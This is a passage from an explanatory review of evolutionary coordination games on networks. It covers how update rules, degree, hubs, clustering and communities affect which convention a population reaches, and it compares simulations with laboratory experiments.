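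- Death–birth: a random player gives up their choice and copies a neighbour, with better earners slightly more likely to be copied.
- Imitation: the same, except that the player's own choice also competes and may be kept.

In their coordination game, joint A pays a, joint B pays 2, a lone B-player gets 1 and a lone A-player gets 0. A is Pareto-dominant when a is above 2, but risk-dominant only when a is above 3. In a population where everyone meets everyone, A needs a > 3 to win from a starting share of one half. On a graph it needs only

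a > (3k + 1)/(k + 1) under death–birth, and

a > (3k + 7)/(k + 3) under imitation.

| Links per player (k) | Required a, death–birth | Required a, imitation | Tipping share in the running example, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.67 | 21% |
| 10 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 49% |
| Very many | 3 | 3 | 57% |

The two formulas apply only to this payoff table. The last column applies the equations behind them to the running example's payoffs. A wins from a starting share of one half if players have fewer than 11 links under imitation, or fewer than 13 under death–birth. *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* derives a similar condition for networks made up of communities with different numbers of links.

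Ohtsuki and Nowak also considered pairwise comparison, in which a player looks at one random neighbour and is more likely to copy them the more they earn. This is close to proportional imitation, and it gives A no help. The graph changes the game as if a lone A-player received an extra

(R + S − T − P)/(k − 2)

from each B-neighbour, and a lone B-player received that much less from each A-neighbour. The numerator is 0 exactly where A and B tie on risk, so the boundary between them stays in the same place for every k. Raducha and San Miguel found the same in their simulations of proportional imitation, where selection was not weak.

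The rules differ in whose payoffs they compare. Pairwise comparison compares neighbours, so when an A-player is compared with a B-player, the B-player has earned 7 from their interaction and the A-player 0. Under death–birth, two neighbours of the same person compete to be copied, and on a large random graph they are rarely neighbours of each other. The B-player then lacks that advantage, while the A-player still benefits from being more likely than average to have A-neighbours.

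Proportional imitation can favour A when each person makes the same choice in two different games. In *Evolutionary games on multilayer networks*, Raducha and San Miguel (2022) simulated this with 1,000 people who each had 8 neighbours. A was risk-dominant in one game and B in the other, by the same margin. When both games were stag hunts, proportional imitation nearly always led to A. Best response favoured neither convention.

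### Why rings and random graphs seem to disagree

Raducha and San Miguel describe their result for imitate-the-best as the reverse of the one for rings, because A needs enough links on a ring but few enough on a random graph. Much of this conflict disappears when we compare the same range of links per player. On a ring of fixed size, going beyond four links per player also works against A in the running example, and the simulations by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show the same tendency. Adding links helps A only in the step from two to four. Raducha and San Miguel's results for unequal payoffs don't cover that step. They start at eight links because sparser populations often freeze in a mixture of both choices.

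A also spreads differently on a ring than on a random graph, even when every player has eight links. On the ring, the last A-player in a long row has four A-neighbours. The first B-player after the row earns 44 and can see an A-player with seven A-neighbours, who earns 70. On the random graph, when a cluster of A-players has grown outwards from one person, a typical player on its edge has one neighbour inside the cluster and seven outside, and so earns 10. The B-players just outside earn about 35 and see no A-player earning more than they do, although someone two steps away earns 80.

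Extra links on a ring therefore let outsiders see further into a cluster, at least at first. On a random graph, they mostly give each player at a cluster's edge more neighbours outside it. A small cluster has little chance of spreading there unless people can see beyond their own neighbours. In Raducha and San Miguel's simulations, A could succeed in another way, because half the population chose it from the start and some A-players happened to have favourable neighbours. The ring theorems concern populations that make rare mistakes and have unlimited time, so their results don't depend on the starting share. Neither set of results shows what imitators who make rare mistakes would do in the long run on a large random graph.

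## Which features of a network matter besides the number of links?

Imitators can reach different conventions on a ring than on a random graph, even if every player has eight links in both. In the networks discussed so far, players have mostly had similar numbers of links. In a scale-free network, the fraction of players with k links falls only as a power of k, roughly k^(−γ), so most players have few links while a small number, called hubs, have a great many.

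### Why hubs lower the critical incentive

The refined formula by Cimini for the critical incentive in the baseline game allows for unequal degrees. Well-connected cooperators earn more, and imitators also see them more often, so degree counts twice. If a random share ρ₀ of players cooperates at the start, cooperation spreads when

α > c⟨k⟩ / (ρ₀⟨k²⟩),

where ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ are the averages of k and k² over all players. On a standard random graph, this differs little from the simpler formula c/(kρ₀).

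On a scale-free network, players with k links contribute k² × k^(−γ) = k^(2−γ) to the average of k². The sum of these contributions up to the largest degree, K, grows roughly as K^(3−γ). If γ is between 2 and 3, the sum grows without limit as the network and its hubs get larger, while the average degree levels off. The critical incentive therefore falls towards zero.

Cimini and colleagues simulated networks with γ = 2.5, at least 3 links per player and at most about √n links, where n is the number of players. With these values, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ works out at √(3K). For c = 0.5 and half the population cooperating at the start, the formula gives:

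| Players | Largest degree | Average degree | ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ | Critical incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 17 | 0.058 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 55 | 0.018 |

A lower critical incentive doesn't always benefit the average player. With a million players and α = 0.02, the formula predicts full cooperation. The largest hub would then earn 19.5, but a player with three links would lose 0.44, and the average player would lose 0.33. Players would be copying hubs whose success depends on links that the imitators don't have.

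### Where the simulations disagree

In the simulations, the incentive at which cooperation first appears did fall towards zero as the networks grew. But the formula predicts a jump from no cooperation to full cooperation, whereas cooperation rose gradually through mixed states as α increased. Under proportional imitation, these mixed states were not Nash equilibria. Full cooperation becomes an equilibrium only at α = c/3 = 0.167, where the players with three links break even.

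The approximation effectively gives everyone new neighbours in every round, which probably explains the difference. In a fixed network, a player with three links may never have a hub as a neighbour. A player who does may copy the hub, lose by cooperating, and then copy a non-cooperator.

Best response also produced a gradual rise, because players with different degrees need different incentives. In Cimini's approximation, a player with k links cooperates if αkΘ > c, where Θ is the chance that a random link leads to a cooperator. For γ = 2.5 and a minimum of three links, the share of links leading to players with more than x links is √(3/x) in a very large network. Setting x = c/(αΘ) and solving for Θ gives Θ = 3α/c, or 6α when c = 0.5. The fraction of players who cooperate is then (6α)³. The next table compares this fraction with the largest possible group of cooperators on a standard random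 graph with the same average degree of 9.

| Incentive (α) | Cooperators on the scale-free network | Largest cooperating group on the random graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | none |
| 0.10 | 22% | 83% |
| 0.15 | 73% | 98% |

Cimini writes that cooperation survives however small the incentive, but the remaining cooperators can be a small minority of players, the hubs. Unequal degrees help cooperation when the incentive is low, because the hubs can sustain one another. At higher incentives, unequal degrees hold cooperation back, because more than half the players have five links or fewer.

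### When players know only their own degree

Galeotti and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different model. Their players choose once, knowing their own degree (number of neighbours) and the distribution of degrees in the population, but not their neighbours' degrees. Someone with more links therefore expects more cooperating neighbours, so if cooperating is worthwhile for a player with k links, it is worthwhile for everyone with more. Every equilibrium has a threshold degree, τ. Players with more than τ links cooperate, those with fewer don't, and those with exactly τ may do either.

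For example, suppose half the population has 4 links and half has 12, with c = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A random link leads to a player with 12 links three times out of four. If only the players with 12 links cooperate, each of them expects nine cooperating neighbours and a gain of 0.4. A player with 4 links expects three cooperating neighbours and would lose 0.2 by cooperating.

When players know the whole network, those with more links are not always more willing to cooperate. A player whose 20 neighbours have no other links will never cooperate, because none of those neighbours will. But seven players who are all linked to one another can cooperate with only six links each.

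Cimini and colleagues checked the rule against the equilibria that best response reached in their simulations. Near the critical incentive, cooperation generally rose with degree, with a fairly sharp step in large networks, as the rule predicts. On random graphs, the overall level of cooperation also matched the prediction at the critical incentive. It did not match well at some other incentives or on scale-free networks.

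It also matters which players the hubs are linked to. Cimini and colleagues varied this on scale-free networks of 10,000 players. Where hubs tended to link to other hubs, cooperation took hold at a lower incentive because the hubs supported one another. But this left the poorly connected players mostly linked to one another, and they needed a higher incentive than before. Linking hubs to poorly connected players had the opposite effect and made the transition sharper. Neither arrangement changed the general pattern.

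Hubs have no such advantage in the pairwise game, where every player needs the same share of their neighbours to make the better choice too. Tomassini and Pestelacci simulated best response on random and scale-free networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 6, and found little difference between them. Dall'Asta found that in the poorer equilibria of a game with share thresholds, the players making the better choice were mostly those with few links. A player with three neighbours may need only one or two of them to make that choice, while a hub needs many.

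### How a population freezes in a mixture

A population may also fail to settle on any convention. Raducha and San Miguel studied this in a game like choosing a side of the road, where two players who match earn 1 each and two who don't earn nothing. Neither convention is better or safer than the other, so all that matters is whether everyone ends up with the same one. They ran 500 simulations for each number of links. The 1,000 players again had equal numbers of links and started out split about evenly between the two conventions.

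Populations began to reach a shared convention at four links per player under best response and proportional imitation, and at about nine under imitate-the-best. Some runs ended with everyone making the same choice at 15 links, but a few got stuck with a mixture of choices even at 60.

Best responders can get stuck when each player has three links. Suppose the players in a closed loop all choose A. Each has two neighbours in the loop and only one outside it, so none of them wants to switch, whatever the rest of the population does. A random graph with three links per player has many such loops.

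With four links each, players in a loop may have two neighbours on each choice and be indifferent. If indifferent players sometimes switch, the loop can dissolve. A group is then stable only if each member has at least three of their four neighbours inside it, and small groups on a random graph rarely have that many internal links. With five links, three of the five neighbours are enough. This would explain why best responders sometimes froze with 5, 7, 9 or 11 links each but not with even numbers from four upwards. The odd–even pattern disappeared on standard random graphs, where players have different numbers of links.

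Under imitate-the-best, where players copy the highest earner they can see, the number of links needed for coordination rose with population size. In simulations with 500 to 16,000 players, it grew roughly as the logarithm of the population or as its 0.1 power. On the second estimate, a population ten times as large needs about 26% more links. Population size made no difference under the other two rules. The increase may occur because a larger population has more places where pockets of agreement can form by chance. A player whose neighbours mostly make the same choice earns a lot, which keeps those neighbours on that choice. If such pockets form around both choices, players can stop switching very early, with both choices still in use.

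Imitators therefore need enough links to agree on a convention, but in the games with unequal payoffs, they were more likely to agree on the better one when they had fewer links.

### Many poor equilibria

In Dall'Asta's threshold games, a player adopts a choice if at least a share θ of their neighbours have, and full adoption is best for everyone. The number of poor equilibria that can trap best responders grows exponentially with the population. For example, if each player has four neighbours and θ is 0.35, a player needs at least two adopting neighbours to adopt. A loop of adopters can then sustain itself without spreading, because a player next to the loop usually has only one neighbour in it.

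If a network contains 20 such loops, far enough apart that each can adopt or not independently of the others, it has more than a million equilibria. Each additional loop doubles that number.

This example, however, has no equilibria with almost full adoption. A non-adopter stays one only if at least three of their four neighbours are also non-adopters, and on a random graph only a large group can give every member that many neighbours within the group. So the poor equilibria extend only up to a certain level of adoption, and the only equilibrium above that level is full adoption. Best response ends in one of the poor equilibria if the starting share of adopters is low, but reaches full adoption if that share is above a critical level.

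With four links per player, these traps matter most when θ is between 1/4 and 1/2. In that range, full adoption is stochastically stable, but a single adopter can't start the spread.

Dall'Asta also raised the average degree of random graphs from 6 to 10. With θ fixed at 0.3, full adoption required a larger starting share of adopters. When θ fell from 0.3 to 0.18, so that the average player still needed about two adopting neighbours, the range of poor equilibria shrank and escaping from them became easier. Again, the effect of extra links depended on whether the threshold was a share or a count of neighbours. In further simulations with θ = 0.55, where full adoption is better but not risk-dominant, extra links hardly moved the tipping point but made the population less likely to get stuck between the two conventions.

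### A hundred thousand small networks

Buskens and Snijders tried to separate the effects of several network features that usually vary together. They simulated a pairwise coordination game with 81 sets of payoffs on 112,614 connected networks of 2 to 25 players, including every connected network with up to eight players. In one version, players used best response. In the other, each player started with a 50% chance of making each choice, and shifted that chance by 10 percentage points per round towards the choice that would have been the best response. Both versions led to the same conclusions.

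The features of most interest were:

- density: the fraction of all possible links that exist
- centralisation: the standard deviation of the players' degrees, divided by the number of players
- segmentation: among pairs of players who are not neighbours, the fraction who are at least three links apart.

They also recorded how many players had an odd number of neighbours. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the final share of players making the better choice, with the other features held constant. In the table, an entry of 0.20 means that going from 0 to 1 on a feature raised the share by 20 percentage points.

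| Feature | q between 1/2 and 3/5 | q between 3/5 and 2/3 | q of 2/3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| Centralisation | 0.086 | −0.004 | 0.009 |
| Segmentation | −0.10 | 0.094 | 0.006 |
| Share of players with an odd number of neighbours | 0.30 | 0.056 | −0.001 |

The features vary by different amounts, so comparing their raw coefficients can be misleading. A typical difference between networks (one standard deviation) in either density or the share of players with an odd number of neighbours changed the outcome by about 5 percentage points in the first range. A typical difference in segmentation changed it by about 2 points, and one in centralisation by about 1.

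Nearly all these effects fade as q rises, because the better choice becomes rare and the network has less to influence. The average share on the better choice was 27% when q was just above 1/2, around 15% near the running example's 4/7, 4% between 3/5 and 2/3, and 0.2% above 2/3. Segmentation is the exception. It stops the better choice from spreading through the whole network, but it also protects small groups who have already adopted it, and that protection matters more when nearly everyone else is settling on the other choice.

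### Why density helps when q doesn't depend on degree

Density matters even though the share threshold is the same for everyone, because the number of neighbours choosing A must be a whole number. A player with three neighbours, for example, can't have exactly 57% of them choose A. The next table shows how often a player in the running example would prefer A if each neighbour were equally likely to choose A or B.

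| Neighbours | A-neighbours needed | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 31% |
| 5 | 3 | 50% |
| 8 | 5 | 36% |
| 9 | 6 | 25% |
| 12 | 7 | 39% |
| 24 | 14 | 27% |
| 100 | 58 | 7% |

A player with an even number of neighbours chooses B when those neighbours are split equally between A and B. Equal splits become rarer as the number of neighbours grows, so the chance of preferring A rises from 25% with two neighbours to 39% with twelve. Players with three or five neighbours can't have an equal split, and they prefer A if a bare majority of their neighbours choose it. Beyond about 14 neighbours, a bare majority is no longer enough for any player, and further links reduce the chance of preferring A. In networks of at most 25 players, many players have few enough neighbours that extra links still help.

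Density also matters because a small population may start with a majority on A by chance. Suppose ten players each start on A or B with equal probability and then revise one at a time by best response. If all ten are linked to one another, they end up on A about 25% of the time. On a ring where each player has two neighbours, they do so only about 1% of the time, because any two adjacent B-players are enough to convert everyone else. This advantage shrinks as the population grows. With 100 fully linked players, the chance of ending on A is about 8%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero.

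So the result doesn't contradict the simulations on large networks, where the number of links had no effect on which convention best responders chose. Density favours the riskier convention, which is the better one only when q is above 1/2. Buskens and Snijders point out that the effects vanish when q is 1/2, because the two choices are then interchangeable. For q below 1/2 the effects reverse, since swapping the names of the choices turns one case into the other. If A is both better and safer, a small network is therefore slightly less likely to settle on A when it is denser.

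Buskens and Snijders suggest two reasons why earlier studies of large networks found so little effect of network features. Those studies averaged over many payoffs for which no network feature matters. They also compared types of network, such as scale-free networks and grids, which may differ in both centralisation and segmentation, so that the effects cancel out. A third reason, from the calculation above, is that chance majorities hardly ever occur in a large population.

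### Clustering and communities

In many social networks, a person's friends are often friends with one another. Dall'Asta found that this clustering can help a good choice spread. On random networks with about four links per player and θ = 0.3, adding triangles reduced the range of poor equilibria. A player needs two adopting neighbours to adopt, and two adopters who know each other are more likely to have a friend in common.

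In *Promotion of cooperation on networks*, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez compared random networks with regular grids in which everyone had the same number of links, either 4 or 8, so any difference must come from how the links were arranged. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting always gives the individual a higher payoff, the arrangement mattered significantly under imitate-the-best but not under proportional imitation. Buskens and Snijders report that the same researchers found best response largely unaffected by the network.

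Tomassini and Pestelacci studied larger structures called communities, whose members have many links to one another and few to outsiders. They used a real coauthorship network of 1,024 researchers and artificial networks with similar properties. In their simplest game, two players each earned a if both chose A, 1 − a if both chose B, and nothing if they chose differently.

When the two conventions had equal payoffs, everyone in a scale-free network often ended up choosing the same one, while the social networks always kept a mixture. Even at a = 0.55, when A was better for everyone, about 16% of the researchers still chose B in a typical run. They belonged to communities cohesive enough to keep choosing B when the rest of the network chose A.

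When players chose wrongly 2% of the time, however, a very small payoff advantage was enough for A to take over the social networks, even if nobody chose it at first. A needed a smaller advantage there than on random or scale-free networks. As in Morris's chain of groups, mistakes could convert communities to A one at a time.

Tomassini and Pestelacci conclude that communities promote efficient outcomes. In this game, however, the better convention is also the safer one, because a player who fails to match earns nothing either way. Results were more mixed in their stag hunts, where the better convention can be the riskier one. When players made no mistakes, communities allowed A to survive where B was risk-dominant, but they also allowed B to survive where A was both better and safer. When players sometimes made mistakes, most populations again settled on a single convention.

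## Do people in experiments reach the better convention more often on denser networks?

When cooperating has a fixed cost, people in laboratory experiments cooperate more on denser networks. In pairwise games, where a player needs a certain share of neighbours on A, extra links have made no clear difference. This is roughly what the theory predicts, but few experiments have varied only the number of links, and most have compared only a handful of groups.

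### Games with a fixed cost

In *Social Network Effects on Coordination*, Zhang and Bolton (2012) tested almost exactly the baseline game. Participants decided whether to buy a phone that was useful only with others who had the same one. A buyer paid 100 or 130 points and gained 80 for each neighbour who also bought, while a non-buyer gained nothing. Everyone had two or three neighbours, and at either price a buyer profited only if at least two of them also bought.

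Each group had eight people, who played 20 rounds and got new neighbours in every round. Half the people on the denser networks had three links, compared with a quarter on the sparser ones, so the average number of links rose only from 2.25 to 2.5. Participants knew how many neighbours they had and how common each number of neighbours was, but nothing else about the network. There were five groups for each combination of price and density, or 160 people in all.

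On the denser networks, more than 90% of people bought the phone in every round. On the sparser ones, about 50% to 70% did. The price had little effect on these percentages. On the sparser networks, people with three links bought much more often than people with two. At the higher price, buying fell sharply over time in two of the five sparse groups.

A small change in the network had a surprisingly large effect. People with two links faced the same payoffs on both kinds of network, but they chose to buy 95.5% of the time on the denser ones and about half the time on the sparser ones. The gap was there from the first round, so learning can't explain it.

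Beliefs about neighbours explain part of it. Suppose a person with two links expects everyone with three links to buy and everyone else with two links to buy half the time. On the denser network, each neighbour then buys with probability 75%, and at a price of 100 the person expects to gain 20 by buying. On the sparser network the probability is 62.5%, and the person expects to break even. But at a price of 130 the same person would expect to lose 10 even on the denser network, and people there still bought just as often, so they must have been more optimistic about one another than this example assumes.

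Charness, Feri and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental Games on Networks*, also used games in which an extra neighbour who doesn't cooperate doesn't reduce a player's payoff. They studied networks of five and 20 people. Cooperation was more common on better-connected networks, among people with more links, and where people's neighbours tended to be linked to one another. The experiments had 580 participants in all, some of whom played games in which people gain by acting differently from their neighbours.

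Knowing the network also helped. Groups of five settled on the efficient equilibrium when they could see which network they were on, but found a demanding efficient equilibrium much harder to reach when they knew only their own number of links and the odds of each possible network. An extra treatment suggested that even minimal uncertainty pushes people towards the safe choice.

In both studies, extra links also raised the payoff from full cooperation. People on denser networks may therefore have cooperated because they needed a smaller share of their neighbours to join in, because the possible reward was larger, or for both reasons.

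### Rings and closed groups

In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus compared two networks with the same number of links per player. People in fixed groups of three quickly coordinated on the Pareto-dominant convention, while people on a ring eventually coordinated on the risk-dominant one. *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures* (Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser, 2000) reports these results in more detail and adds four new treatments.

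In their game, two A-players got 90 each and two B-players got 80 each. If the choices differed, the A-player got 10 and the B-player 60, which gives a share threshold of

q = 70/(30 + 70) = 0.7.

A player's payoff in each round was either the average or the lowest of the payoffs from all neighbours. Eight separate populations played each version for 20 rounds.

| Network | Players | Links per player | Payoff | A in round 1 | A over all rounds | Populations that ever reached all-A |
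|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group | 3 | 2 | worst | 71% | 85% | 7 of 8 |
| Ring | 8 | 2 | worst | 53% | 25% | 1 of 8 |
| Closed group | 3 | 2 | average | 75% | 88% | 8 of 8 |
| Ring | 8 | 2 | average | 69% | 72% | 5 of 8 |
| Ring | 16 | 4 | average | 53% | 66% | 4 of 8 |
| Lattice | 16 | 4 | average | 49% | 39% | 1 of 8 |

The 1998 result depended on the worst-payoff rule, under which a single B-neighbour cuts an A-player's payoff to 10. With average payoffs, an A-player with one neighbour playing A and one playing B gets 50, and the difference between rings and closed groups was not statistically significant. Buskens and Snijders cite the 1998 result without mentioning this rule. Even under the worst-payoff rule, only four of the eight rings ended on B, according to the results section by Berninghaus and colleagues, although all eight reached the B-convention at some point. Their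 introduction says that all eight ended on B.

The closed groups were also much smaller than the rings. Each person in a group of three has only two others to convince, and everyone sees what everyone else does. Berninghaus and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil in which everyone interacted with everyone else in their group, yet small groups coordinated on the best equilibrium and large groups on the worst.

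Only the two rings with average payoffs test the effect of extra links. Going from two links to four had no significant effect on how often people chose A across the 20 rounds. However, the ring with four links also had twice as many people, and they chose A less often in the first round than people with two links did.

Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d’interactions et problème de coordination*, avoided the problem of unequal populations by using only groups of eight. Each group played 50 rounds, and each player met one partner per round. In half the groups, the partner could be anyone in the group. In the other half, the players were arranged in a ring and met one of their two neighbours. In the table, a group ended on A if at least seven of its eight members chose A in the last round. Each cell covers four groups.

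| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | q | Whole group: A in round 1 | Whole group: ended on A | Ring: A in round 1 | Ring: ended on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 0, 25, 30 | 0.55 | 81% | 4 of 4 | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| 50, 0, 30, 40 | 0.67 | 81% | 3 of 4 | 69% | 2 of 4 |
| 45, 0, 35, 40 | 0.80 | 78% | 2 of 4 | 66% | 0 of 4 |

Nine of the 12 whole groups ended on A, compared with six of the 12 rings. Part of this gap comes from how many people began on A. Four rings began with five or fewer people on A, and all four ended on B. When at least seven people began on A, all six whole groups and six of the eight rings ended on A.

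The results on the rings also depended on q, which best response can't explain. When q is above one half, a player with two neighbours should choose A only if both of them do, so all three games should have led to the same outcome. People evidently responded to the size of the payoffs as well as to which choice paid more.

### Other arrangements of the same number of links

People had four neighbours on both the 16-player ring and the lattice (a square grid whose opposite edges are joined). They received identical instructions and didn't know which network they were on, but they chose A significantly more often on the ring (66% of the time) than on the lattice (39%).

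Under best response, A has a better chance of surviving on the lattice than on the ring. With q = 0.7, an A-player keeps playing A only if at least three of their four neighbours do. Two adjacent rows of A-players can survive on the lattice because each player in them has three A-neighbours. On the ring, the last A-player in a row has only two. No lattice population in the experiment settled into such a mixture.

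Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that people on the lattice became more cautious because they saw their neighbours change more often. People changed their choice 14.1% of the time on the lattice and 10.9% of the time on the ring, and those who had seen more changes were more likely to choose B. Simulated players who followed the same rule on both networks also changed more often on the lattice (50% of the time) than on the ring (27%).

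The lattice is like a chessboard, where every white square borders only black squares. The simulated players reacted only to their neighbours' last choices, so players on white squares responded only to players on black squares, and vice versa. A player's choices in two successive rounds therefore came from two separate chains of influence, which agreed only half the time, and this produced the simulated 50%. Real people often repeat their own last choice, which helps to explain why they changed much less.

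*Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013) compared random networks with networks made of tight groups. Each network had 20 people with five neighbours each. In the grouped networks, four of a person's five neighbours belonged to the same group as that person and were all linked to one another. Two neighbours who both chose A got 5 each, and two who both chose B got 3 each. If they chose differently, the A-player got 1 and the B-player got 4. This makes q = 2/3, so a player earned more from A than from B only if at least four of their five neighbours chose A. Four sets of 20 people each played on four networks in turn, for 30 rounds per network.

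About 85% of people chose A in the first round, and nearly everyone did later. There was no significant difference between the networks. In 75% of the tight groups, all five members ended on A. Two of the eight clustered networks ended in a stable mixture, with some groups on A and others on B.

Best response predicted a clear difference. In simulations that started with 85% on A, the random network ended with about 31% fewer A-players than the clustered one. On a random network, a player has an 84% chance of having at least four A-neighbours at that starting share, so A slowly loses ground. A tight group whose five members all choose A can keep doing so whatever outsiders do. (The paper's conclusion ranks the two networks the other way round, but its abstract agrees with this calculation.)

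In *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, Cassar (2007) found that people tended to coordinate on A in all three kinds of network, but chose it significantly more often in small-world networks, which combine clusters of mutual neighbours with short routes between distant players. Buskens and Snijders describe these networks as scale-free, but small-world networks do not need the large hubs that scale-free networks have. According to Antonioni and colleagues, each run had 18 players with about four neighbours each, lasted 80 rounds on average, and used payoffs equivalent to those in their own experiment. They consider the differences small and doubt their statistical significance, since there were only ten runs across the three kinds of network.

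In *Equilibrium selection in network coordination games*, Frey, Corten and Buskens (2012) used networks of six people. The network did not affect how likely inexperienced groups were to reach the Pareto-dominant convention. Experienced people coordinated on it.

### Why the results disagree

Many of these experiments were too small to detect anything but a large effect. Members of a population influence one another, so each population counts as one independent observation. If a treatment has only four groups, a standard rank test can find a significant difference only when the results of the two treatments hardly overlap. Boun My and colleagues found nine successes in 12 whole groups and six in 12 rings. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

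The choice of payoffs may have hidden some effects. In the simulations by Buskens and Snijders, density mattered mainly when q was between 1/2 and 3/5. Most of the experiments with pairwise games used a q of 2/3 or more. Boun My and colleagues included a game with q = 0.55, but all eight groups that played it ended on A, so outcomes did not differ between networks.

People also start with A more often than many models assume. Simulations often begin with half the population on each choice, but in the first round 78% of the people studied by Boun My and colleagues chose A, as did about 85% of those studied by Antonioni and colleagues. With q = 2/3, both shares are above the tipping point for a large population in which everyone interacts with everyone. If nearly every group soon reaches A, the network can make little difference. Buskens and Snijders suggest that this is partly why Frey and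 colleagues found no effect.

The experiments also differed in how much participants knew. Berninghaus and colleagues didn't tell people that they were on a ring or a lattice, while Boun My and colleagues showed them a diagram of the ring. In most runs of Frey and colleagues' experiment, people could see everyone's choices and positions. Charness and colleagues found that uncertainty about the network made the safe choice more attractive, which suggests that such differences matter.

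### Which update rule do people follow?

People usually choose a best response to what their neighbours did in the previous round. In the experiment by Boun My and colleagues, they did so about 86% of the time in whole groups and 81% of the time on rings. When they deviated, they often chose A.

The clearest evidence comes from people with two neighbours, one playing A and one playing B. In the games Berninghaus and colleagues studied, B is the best response in that position. With average payoffs, people still chose A 70% of the time in closed groups and 53% of the time on rings. On rings with the worst-payoff rule, where choosing A in that position lowers their payoff much more, they chose it only 36% of the time.

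This persistence faded over time. On the rings with average payoffs, people in the same position chose A 60% of the time in the first ten rounds and 40% of the time in the last ten. They may have accepted a small loss early on to persuade their neighbours to choose A, since succeeding is worth more when many rounds remain. Boun My and colleagues similarly suggest that people on a ring may try to persuade their neighbours by repeatedly choosing A, since two people seem easier to persuade than seven.

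People also tend to repeat their own last choice. On the same rings, among people with one neighbour choosing A and the other choosing B, those who had just chosen A chose it again 80% of the time, and those who had just chosen B did so 82% of the time.

These habits make one mistake less likely to convert a whole ring. Under best response, both neighbours of a lone B-player switch to B. But if each stays with A 80% of the time, both stay about 65% of the time. The lone B-player, who has two A-neighbours, goes back to A about half the time. So in the next round the mistake disappears, remains alone or spreads, each about a third of the time. This fits Frey and colleagues' finding that people's reactions to deviations cast doubt on the idea that mistakes favour the risk-dominant convention.

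Antonioni and colleagues conclude that their participants did not follow pure best response. Under that rule, the chance of choosing A would jump from 0 to 1 once more than two thirds of a participant's neighbours chose A. In the experiment, it rose gradually with the number of neighbours choosing A, with at most a small jump at two thirds. When Antonioni and colleagues simulated players who followed the participants' actual rule, the simulations no longer produced the predicted difference between the two networks, which was also absent in the laboratory.

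Gradual responses like these resemble the logit rule, in which people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. But the simple logit rule leaves out people's tendency to repeat their last choice and their early attempts to keep A going. Over 20 to 50 rounds, these two behaviors can matter more than the forces that determine which convention wins in the very long run.

The experiments by Berninghaus and colleagues and by Antonioni and colleagues couldn't test whether, as simulations predict, imitators reach A more easily on sparse random graphs. Participants learned only how many neighbours had made each choice, so they couldn't copy the neighbour who earned the most.

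Choi, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Relation between Network Centrality and Individual Choice*, showed all participants everyone's choices and payoffs. Groups of 25 people played for 40 rounds, changing network position after each one. In some of the games, as in a coordination game, people gained more from their own effort when their neighbours also made more effort. But participants chose an effort level between 0 and 40 instead of one of two options, and each game had only one equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't show which of two conventions imitators would reach.

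If people had played best responses, the groups would have reached equilibrium within a few rounds, but they didn't. At equilibrium on one network, five well-connected people would choose an effort of 25 and the other 20 would choose 12.5. People in more central positions made more effort, but the difference was smaller than predicted. Choi and colleagues reproduced the observed choices with a model in which people imitate others based on their earnings and positions in the network.

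## What changes when players prefer different conventions?

In most of the games so far, all players agreed about which convention was better. Players can also disagree, as when two coauthors have different favourite operating systems. Each would like the other to switch, but would rather use the less familiar system than one that is incompatible with their coauthor's. Hernández, Muñoz-Herrera and Sánchez (2013), in *Heterogeneous network games*, study coordination on a network among players with opposed tastes, and their 2011 working paper derives the equilibria step by step.

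Each player likes one of two choices, A or B. A player who makes the liked choice earns r, plus r for each neighbour who makes the same choice. A player who makes the disliked choice earns 1, plus 1 for each neighbour who makes the same choice. (In the sources, these rewards are α and β, so r is α/β. This α is unrelated to the cooperation incentive.) The reward ratio r is between 1 and 2, so a player with only one neighbour earns more by matching that neighbour on the disliked choice (2) than by making the liked choice alone (r).

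Suppose Ann likes A, Bob likes B, they are each other's only neighbour, and r is 1.5:

| | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses A | Ann 3, Bob 2 | 1.5 each |
| Ann chooses B | 1 each | Ann 2, Bob 3 |

Both conventions are equilibria, but neither is Pareto-dominant, because Ann earns more under A and Bob earns more under B. If Bob also preferred A, each would earn 3 under A and 2 under B, so A would be Pareto-dominant.

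### When does a player give up the liked choice?

Suppose m of a player's k neighbours make the choice the player likes. Making it too earns r(1 + m), while the other choice earns 1 + k − m. The player therefore keeps the liked choice if r(1 + m) ≥ 1 + k − m, or

m ≥ (k + 1 − r)/(r + 1).

With eight neighbours, a player needs four on the liked choice at r = 1, where preferences have no effect. At r = 2 the formula gives 7/3, so three are enough. Three are also enough at r = 1.5, where Ann and Bob both make the choice they like if three, four or five of their eight neighbours choose A. If fewer than three choose A, both players choose B, and if more than five do, both choose A.

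As the number of neighbours grows, the required share approaches 1/(r + 1), which falls from 50% at r = 1 to 33% at r = 2. The preference still matters when a player has many links, because r multiplies the reward from every link. If liking a choice instead added a single bonus of 2, and each matching neighbour added 1, a player would need three of eight neighbours but 39 of 80, which is almost half. With r = 1.5 and no such bonus, a player needs only 32 of 80. *On discrete preferences and coordination* studies a related family of games, in which a player's own preference can count for nothing, as in pure coordination, for everything, or for anything in between.

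Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, let every player have a different payoff table. They prove that players who want to match can always be treated as following the majority, once we give them some imaginary neighbours who never change their choice. In the preference model, liking A is equivalent to having

(r − 1)(k + 2)/(r + 1)

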